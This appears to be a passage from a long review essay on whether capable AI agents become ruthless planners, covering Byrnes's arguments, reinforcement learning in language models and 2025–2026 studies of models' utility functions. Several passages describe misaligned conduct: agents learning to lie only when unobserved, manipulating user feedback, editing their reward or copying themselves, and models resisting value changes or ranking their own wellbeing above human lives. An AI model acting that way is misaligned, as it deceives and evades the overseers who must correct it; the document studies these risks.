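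One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. Byrnes credits imitation for most of what current language models can do, and he expects an AI of this kind to be about as decent as the people it imitates. The other is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning both produce consequentialism. LeCun's agent would use planning, and Silver and Sutton's would use both.

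Byrnes doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond existing human knowledge. Early humans had no examples of science or industry to copy. They invented both over many generations, which he attributes to the reinforcement learning and planning in their brains. He therefore expects superintelligent AI to depend on consequentialism, whether it comes from a new kind of system or a modified language model.

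In his view, consequentialism is ruthless by default, because a search for whatever works will also find methods that the designers would never have approved. A program that learned to play Tetris, for example, paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. In a powerful agent, "it's bad to lie" could turn into "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" could turn into an effort to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, for instance by forcibly drugging people.

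This argument depends on whether the agent cares about people for their own sake, not on whether it is a perfect maximiser. An agent could have circular preferences about routes to the garden, a faulty critic and a search that often misses the best plan, and still plan well enough to push people aside. So the doubts about the configurator and the variance don't answer Byrnes's argument, and neither does Thornley's proof that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing money.

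Byrnes has criticised both LeCun's proposal and Silver and Sutton's on these grounds. LeCun lists empathy among the drives that designers could build in, but doesn't explain how to write it as a formula. If the robot were penalised for visible signs of pain, it could reduce the penalty just as much by staying away from people in pain as by relieving their pain. Silver and Sutton rely on users to correct the reward, but an agent that plans months ahead could learn to influence what users report, or to hide whatever would worry them.

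Byrnes's second category combines agents that act from learned habits with agents that look ahead. Reinforcement learning can select a habit because of its results without producing an agent that looks ahead. DreamerV3's policy, for instance, doesn't compare futures when it acts. It may have learned some ruthless tricks if they earned reward in training, but it can't work out a new one when someone tries to switch it off. This is some reassurance about agents that rely on trained habits, but less about agents capable of the achievements Byrnes has in mind. Developers can't let an agent run thousands of real companies for years until it has good habits, so an agent that runs a company successfully will probably have to foresee many consequences.

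Byrnes argues that such a planner would be ruthless "by default". He also says that humans are consequentialists and that most of them aren't ruthless, because evolution gave them social instincts. So his argument shows that developers would have to do something to make a planner care about people. He is pessimistic because he also claims that nobody yet knows what to do.

### How pure would the consequentialism be?

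Byrnes distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about what happens along the way. Someone who wants a promotion but refuses to lie to get it has both. A pure consequentialist would have only preferences about outcomes, ideally ones far in the future. Byrnes is confident that superintelligent AI will have some preferences of this kind, but he thinks it could have others too.

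LeCun's design adds up the cost of every state in a plan, not just the last one, so designers could in principle penalise a lie at the moment the agent tells it.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers three arguments that he guesses might lead others, such as Yudkowsky, to expect pure consequentialism.

1. Pure consequentialists might outcompete other AIs. Byrnes doesn't find this convincing, because he expects a single AI to take control and prevent any rival from appearing. It could do this without being pure. John von Neumann wasn't a pure consequentialist, but an AI equivalent to a million very fast copies of him could probably manage it.
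2. Preferences about outcomes might drive out the others as the AI reflects on what it wants. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or exaggerated, though he isn't sure. People who make the argument often imagine the other preferences as rules that the AI resents and tries to get round. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their full intelligence into being one.
3. Training selects for high reward, and the system with the highest possible reward might be one that pursues reward and nothing else. Byrnes takes this seriously for the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on what the agent does and what happens as a result. He thinks human compassion comes from a different kind, which also depends on what the person is thinking, and he is trying to work out how to build one for AI.

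Byrnes's answer to the first argument is not very comforting, because he assumes that one AI will take over. If many AI systems competed for decades, those with scruples could lose out to those without, and he would need another answer. His answer to the third argument gives developers something to work on, but it depends on a kind of reward function that no one has yet designed.

He also rejects Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligent AI will behave like a utility maximiser. He thinks the argument assumes what it was supposed to show, that the AI's preferences are purely about outcomes. Thornley's ice-cream example makes a similar point, since an agent that cares about the sequence of trades isn't wasting money when it pays to trade its way back to what it started with.

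### What a planner comes to value

If Turner is right in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a trained agent may value tidy rooms or finished tasks rather than reward itself. Training also can't make an agent want a source of reward it has never tried. Many people avoid heroin because they know they would come to want it.

Byrnes accepts this last point but finds it worrying. An agent judges plans using its critic, and the real reward corrects the critic only after the agent has acted. For most plans this is soon enough. But if the agent plans to edit the reward function or copy itself to another computer, the correction comes too late. An agent that foresees a change to its desires can try to prevent it, as people do when they avoid heroin.

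Turner's argument has little force for agents that search as MuZero does, as Millidge has also pointed out. It also has little force for LeCun's planner, which applies the intrinsic cost directly to the states it predicts. The argument applies better to the agent's reactive mode, and partly to the critic, which may learn to assign value to things that merely tended to come before a low cost.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many learned influences, or shards. Each grew out of past rewards and is active mainly in situations like the ones that produced it. A person might have one shard that responds to cakes when they pass a bakery and another that responds to a friend in trouble. The person's actions depend on which shards are active and how strong they are, and the shards use planning. The person doesn't need a single scale for ranking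 all possible futures.

If this is right, a capable agent might not exploit the errors in its own judgement. A parent who loves a child tries to think of ways to help the child, and doesn't look for whatever plan would give them the strongest impression of having helped. LeCun's actor is closer to looking for the strongest impression, because it keeps changing the plan to lower the predicted cost. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan it picks will have a predicted cost of only about 6.8, because it picks the plan whose cost the critic underestimates most. With a wider search, or a critic that is badly wrong about unfamiliar situations, the chosen plan could be much worse than it looks.

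Shard theory is plausible as a description of people, who seem to want different things in different settings. It is more speculative as a prediction about AI, because developers can build an agent that searches for plans its critic rates highly, and LeCun proposes to do this.

Some commenters on Byrnes's posts have a reply that applies even to a planner of this kind. The critic evaluates the world model's description of a situation, which can include abstract concepts such as honesty. If the critic has learned that lying is bad, the planner will reject a plan that involves a lie, even one nobody would discover. Millidge gives a similar account of human values, in which reward is attached to concepts that a person has learned from their culture.

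Byrnes agrees that an agent could have such a preference, but he expects training to produce a different one. Suppose a robot tells 100 lies, 20 of them in front of a camera. Its owners catch all 20 and none of the others, and the robot receives a cost of 10 for each lie they catch. A critic that has only the concept of lying will do best by predicting a cost of 2 for every lie, which is off by 8 for the lies caught and by 2 for the rest. A critic with the concept of lying on camera can predict every cost exactly. Training reduces the critic's errors, so it favours the second critic, and a planner that uses it will lie whenever the camera is off.

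The order of learning could change this result. If the critic learns early that lying is bad in general, the robot may stop lying, and it would then never find out that lies off camera are not penalised. Turner's point about exploration supports this. But LeCun's critic can also train on states that the world model has only imagined, so the robot could find this out without telling another lie. To prevent that, its designers would need an intrinsic cost that rises whenever the robot lies, whether or not anyone discovers the lie.

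## Language models: trained to predict, then trained by reward

Nobody has yet built LeCun's agent in full. The most capable agents of 2026 are instead large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to solve problems. This method has something in common with both the brain and decision theory, but it comes from neither. People disagree about how much of the models' ability comes from imitating humans and how much from reward. The answer affects what these agents can discover and what goals they are likely to pursue.

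### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network sees a stretch of text from a web page, book or program and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its loss:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the actual next token)

The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability was 1/8. Developers repeat this for trillions of tokens. This is self-supervised learning, like Dreamer 4's training on video.

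Pretraining makes a network both a world model and an imitator. To predict how a report on a chemistry experiment will end, the network has to learn some chemistry, so it becomes a model of the world as text describes it. People wrote the text, so the network also learns to continue a document as its writer might have. It may continue "I'm cold" with "so I'm going to put on my coat". This predicts what a person will do, but if software lets the network control a robot, the same prediction becomes an action.

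Developers then collect examples of good behaviour, such as helpful answers and worked solutions, and train the model to predict them. This is still imitation learning. Developers usually also reward the model for answers that people or other models rate highly, which changes how it responds more than what it can do.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The next stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning on a problem and gives an answer, which a program checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with its paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

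DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets an advantage A based on how its reward r compares with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Answers in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
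|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, three wrong | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Three correct, one wrong | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| All correct or all wrong | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rare success on a hard problem has a large effect because its reward is far above the group's average. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. The group's average takes the place of the critic in an actor-critic system.

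The method also limits how far each update can go. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly this is penalised. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.30. The first term stops rewarding increases once the token's probability reaches 0.36. If the token were in a wrong answer, the first term would stop rewarding decreases once its probability fell to 0.24.

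DeepSeek first applied this method to a pretrained model without giving it any demonstrations. The model, called R1-Zero, at first solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, on a single attempt, and 71.0 per cent by the end of training. When it answered each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 86.7 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check its work. It also mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, on thousands of demonstrations before the reinforcement learning.

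Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. *RL in Name Only?* points out that this kind of training gives every token in an answer equal credit, whether or not it helped, and argues that this indirectly encourages long answers. In the paper's experiments, a simpler method that repeatedly fine-tuned small models on their own answers, including the wrong ones, did about as well as DeepSeek's method on school word problems and a number puzzle. At least on easy tasks, then, RLVR is close to training a model to imitate its own successes.

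### Which parts of the mixed design are present

A language model has much of the design that Byrnes and LeCun describe. Training on prediction gives it a model of the world, and RLVR adds model-free learning from reward. It can also deliberate by writing out possible steps, reading them back and rejecting the bad ones. This gives it more computation before it answers, much as waiting did for the Sokoban network.

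But a language model has no separate planner like MuZero's search. It considers alternatives only if it has learned to write them down, and its actions don't have to follow from what it has written.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap between reasoning and action. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with several buttons, each with its own average reward, and 50 presses to find the best one. With ten buttons, the larger models tried only about 6.5 on average and then stuck with the best they had found. In a separate test, the largest model's reasoning about what to do was correct 87 per cent of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it still pressed the button with the best rewards so far 64 per cent of the time.

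AIXI would have explored further. Reinforcement learning made the Gemma models explore more and act on their reasoning more often, but they still explored too little. The models are fairly small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the best agents of 2026. Still, the experiment shows that a model can write a correct plan and not follow it.

Most language models also don't learn permanently while people use them, whereas a year in a new job changes a person's brain. Developers freeze the network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, before they release it. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at one time.

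### Byrnes's case for imitation

Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their ability from imitation. He agreed that RLVR makes them far more useful, but said it adds little to the knowledge and skills they gain from pretraining.

Byrnes first compares how much information each kind of training provides. In pretraining, every token provides some. In RLVR, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. If pretraining provides an average of 1 bit per token and an RLVR answer is 10,000 tokens long, RLVR provides at most 0.01 per cent as much information over the same number of tokens. Byrnes gives the same figure as a rough possibility for a model that uses half its training computation for RLVR.

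He also compares how much each stage improves the chance of success. An untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10^100 chance of writing a particular 20-token answer. If imitation raises that to 1 in 1,000, it has added about 322 bits, where each bit doubles the chance. If RLVR then raises it to 90 per cent, it has added about 10 more. That last step turns a useless system into a useful one, but training a model by RLVR alone would take an absurdly long time, because an untrained model would almost never produce an answer to reward.

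Further evidence is that people can still read the models' reasoning. The reward in RLVR generally depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary language. If a model owed most of its ability to RLVR, Byrnes would expect its reasoning to look more like random tokens. A commenter replied that readable text doesn't show what has changed inside the model, since a mathematician can have an insight that is hard to put into words and still write it up in standard notation. Byrnes accepted that RLVR may have created some new internal concepts, and he thinks readable reasoning rules out only a complete transformation.

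Experiments on repeated sampling support him. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by how many problems they could solve at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts has about a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98^256). The RLVR-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. In one comparison, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR-trained version by about nine percentage points in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

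Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and that it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. They read some of the reasoning to make sure that lucky guesses didn't explain the result. Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by examining the network's internals. They found that a pretrained model already has the basic steps of reasoning, such as backtracking, and that RLVR mostly teaches it when to use them.

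### The case for reward

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply. The Nvidia team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon, so they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The trained model succeeded on every attempt at some tasks that the original model always failed. The team concluded that long training had produced new ways of solving problems.

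Byrnes isn't convinced. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing is 1 in 10^20, so no researcher could run enough attempts to see it succeed. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model will finish 36 per cent of the time without having learned any new kind of step. The published graphs stop at 256 attempts. The original model had also already learned by imitating R1's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare reward with imitation of humans alone.

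But this reply also makes Yue's result less impressive. A model might be able to do every step of a 20-step project and still never finish it. An agent that can finish the project has a new ability that matters to users, even if it could already do each step.

Both experiments used small models and far less reinforcement learning than leading developers now use. Khatri and colleagues studied larger runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time in total and 100,000 hours in one run. Performance on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve, so the researchers could predict the later part of a run from the earlier part. More reward training kept improving performance well beyond the scale of most academic experiments, but the gains eventually levelled off, at a point that depended on the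 training method. The study measured success rates, so it can't show whether the models were learning new steps or using old ones more reliably.

Another objection is that some information matters more than other information. A model gains many bits from learning what thousands of bakeries are known for, but few of those bits affect how it reasons or what it pursues. A complete reinforcement learning algorithm fits in a few hundred lines of code. A small amount of information in the right place could therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal.

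This would also help explain why companies devote so much computation to RLVR, by one outside guess a fifth or more of the training total. RLVR concentrates on tasks that customers pay for, whereas pretraining teaches a model many things nobody will ask about. Writing a program that checks an answer also often takes less human work than writing out the reasoning behind it.

The two sides disagree more about what to measure than about the evidence. Byrnes is probably right that most of what a language model knows comes from people, but that share is a poor guide to what the finished agent can do.

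It may also be a poor guide to the agent's preferences. Byrnes thinks more RLVR will gradually dilute whatever decency the model has learned from human text. He regards the amount of RLVR so far as small, and considers it a bad sign that it has already caused some ruthless behaviour. Researchers have directly tested a separate question, whether the resulting preferences are consistent.

### Unsolved mathematics

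In arguing for consequentialism, Byrnes claims that imitation can't take an AI far beyond existing human knowledge. Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because an AI can't imitate the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. This was the first time a language model had settled a well-known open problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and much larger claims followed.

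Most of these claims rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But the kernel only confirms that the code proves the statement it contains, so people still have to check that this statement is the problem they wanted to solve.

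The best-checked of the major results is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, written with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

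Outsiders have checked the other results less thoroughly:

- **Navier–Stokes:** In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, the company presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it.
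- **Yang–Mills:** On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The result covers only half of the official problem.
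- **The October manuscripts:** On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports.

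The manuscripts are the best evidence of how widely this ability applies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results followed one fixed procedure. If each group of results answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of the problems. The true success rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and some may still be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

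### Beyond human data, or beyond human ideas?

These results show that a system that learned mostly from human text can prove things no human had proved, so language models aren't limited to what people already know. But the models also learned from reward, and mathematics suits RLVR unusually well because a program can check the work. We therefore can't tell from these results how far imitation alone would have taken them.

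People also contributed to some of them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he hasn't mastered. Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were also working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas for its proof. OpenAI denies this.

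The results don't clearly refute Byrnes's narrower claim, which is that language models work with concepts people have already developed and don't build large new bodies of ideas. He compares them with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, without studying any human games. By contrast, he says, mathematicians who knew the background could quickly understand the solution to the unit distance problem because it used ideas they already had.

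The Yang–Mills proof seems to fit this description. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no similar starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is a long way off.

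The Riemann proof is a harder test. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody yet understands Alpöge's proof well enough to say whether it contains either. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide, but his 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. If mathematicians find a powerful new concept in the missing parts, that will be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, unless the concept came from Alpöge himself. Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could reach the same result without AI by at least one route.

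Even if a model came up with a new concept in mathematics, that might not be much evidence that agents can run businesses. As Understanding AI points out, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, so RLVR has much less reward signal to train on.

### Can a language model learn on the job?

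An agent that works on a project for years will come across ideas that weren't in its training data. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a language model with frozen weights can't absorb them as a person does. By continual learning he means permanent changes that let an agent think in new ways and build further learning on them, as AlphaZero did over millions of games. He doesn't include looking up facts in a database.

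He imagines a transformer that watches a reinforcement learning agent learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to expert play. Developers then freeze the transformer and ask it to continue in the same way. It could imitate the agent at any one level of skill, and perhaps over a few steps of improvement. But to imitate the whole process, it would have to reproduce a million changes to the agent's weights without changing its own. No real network can do this, although AIXI's ideal predictor could.

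In a second thought experiment about new ideas, Byrnes supposes that developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard new problems in the subject. To understand eigenvectors, a reader has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many ideas it can build on top of one another in a single pass. A student would study for weeks, and her brain would change as she learned, so that sentences that had made no sense would gradually become clear.

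The main reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly, and then use its later layers for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the explanations that work best for it. It would also keep the results of its internal processing of the earlier text, which could partly substitute for changes to its weights.

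Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer. Each time the model produces a token, it has to make sense of the textbook and the notes together in one pass, and he doubts that any explanation of eigenvectors is clear enough to be understood that way. His opponent concedes that current models would probably fail the test, but thinks larger ones with more reinforcement learning might pass. The opponent also thinks AI could automate much of AI research without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics.

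No one has run the linear algebra experiment. Alpöge's work offers a hint, since it produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Claude invented concepts early in those pages and relied on them later without any change to its weights, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction. If it only combined ideas from its training data, the proof would be consistent with his view. Nobody has yet shown which happened.

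Many jobs may not require this kind of learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a long context and a good memory system can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. An assistant that keeps accurate notes on a firm's customers and procedures could improve for months, because it already understands customers and procedures in general. Byrnes's argument is stronger for an agent meant to found a new science.

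Developers could also let the weights change. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. This is also an obstacle for Sutton's OaK. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* notes that lack of capacity generally isn't the cause, since a network that forgets when it learns two tasks in turn can typically do both if it learns them together. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a demonstration in its context window. The student attempts the task, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's, which transfers what the model learned from the demonstration into its weights.

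Byrnes would count a system like this as continual learning if it ran indefinitely, because an explicit algorithm changes the weights. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could use the method to develop useful new concepts, since the teacher can only pass on what it has understood from its context. The method looks more promising for an agent that keeps getting new information from its work, such as test results or customers' complaints. Its weights would keep changing after release, so developers would have to keep testing its behaviour as it learned.

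## Tests of whether language models have a utility function

If capable agents drift towards expected-utility maximisation, whether because inconsistency harms them or for some other reason, the choices of stronger language models should fit a single utility function better than those of weaker ones. That function should also predict what the models do outside the test. Since 2025, researchers have found a good deal of evidence for the first prediction and much less for the second.

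### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and the Federal Reserve raising interest rates. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

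A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore treated the utility of each outcome as a random number that varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation, or spread, of σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, using the normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and the means are 1 apart, the number is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 76 per cent of the time. If the means are 3 apart, that rises to 98 per cent. A computer finds the means and spreads that best fit the model's answers, and the means serve as the model's utility function.

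This claim is stronger than saying that any behaviour maximises something, because the function can depend only on the outcomes described and has to predict answers that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

The fitted utilities predicted choices steadily better as the language models got larger. Larger models also answered more decisively, and their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would make a quarter of all trios of outcomes circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. In these models, a simple probe of the network's internal activity also predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

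Besides a consistent ranking, expected utility theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the fitted utility of $0 is −1 and that of $100 is 1, a fifty-fifty gamble between them should have a utility of 0. If the model's choices give it 0.4, the error is 0.4. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had smaller average errors, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to the average utility of the possible candidates, weighted by their chances.

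The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values. The last step of the money-pump argument predicts this, but the models were only comparing descriptions.

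One finding fits expected-utility maximisation less well than the others. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and more money later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. On such a curve, the value of a sum might be the amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay). Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so the agent takes $1,000 now. But if both payments are two years further away, the $1,500 is worth $375 and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the agent prefers to wait. After the two years, it will prefer the $1,000 again. An agent that behaved like this could pay to sign up for the later payment and then pay again to cancel.

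### Wording, order and setting

Researchers already had reasons to distrust questionnaires for language models. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that measures of models' cultural values changed a good deal with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites Shu and colleagues, who found that swapping the order of the answers made models less consistent.

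Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated code. The fitted utilities stayed closely correlated across these variations.

They also have an explanation for the effect of order. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They conclude that always picking the first option is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating these answers as a 50–50 preference made the utility functions fit better.

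But the answers could equally reflect a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. An extra dollar would break the tie if the model were indifferent, but need not if it had a preferential gap, and the sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two. A forced choice can't record a gap directly, so the finding that larger models are more decisive doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

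A habit of picking the first option could expose an agent to a money pump if someone else decides the order of the options.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another.

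When it was writing a school essay, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. With no writing task, it didn't do so for any region. It was also the most sensitive of the five models to the setting, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. If capable models were settling on one fixed utility function, we would expect them to be less sensitive to the setting than small ones, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

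A model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what the post's author would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. Their ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero. Even so, a utility function measured with a bare question can't safely predict the trade-offs a model will make while it works.

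### One ranking or several?

The random-utility model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven language models with public weights. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, a single ranking with equal noise on every item implies it will pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, and they still did so when the wording and order were fixed.

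This result is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it seems, because that paper's formula lets each outcome have its own spread, and a single ranking with unequal spreads can break the 80 per cent rule. But Chawla and colleagues also found circular preferences, which a single ranking can't produce. In dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

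They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another each time it answers. Its combined answers can then go in circles, as with the company board that decides by majority vote. On the car dilemmas, their method found a single ranking in Google's Gemma 4 31B, the equivalent of almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B, and between two and three in people's pooled answers.

These rankings aren't necessarily sets of values, though. The same method found almost five rankings in a small model, OLMo 3 7B, when the question was which of two American cities has more people. The model may rely on different clues at different times, presumably without changing what it counts as a large population. It could be doing the same in moral dilemmas.

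Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the sizes of utilities as well as their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, they asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase should pay $10 to swap the vase for the lamp. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about their own.

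### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe one of these comparisons, in which a model first judges whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and is then told that it controls the trolley. They object that the second case is as hypothetical as the first.

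In one study, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between sorting a short list of words and sorting one twice as long. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional tasks to start. The models avoided long tasks more when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect is equivalent to choosing an otherwise similar question about 86 per cent of the time.

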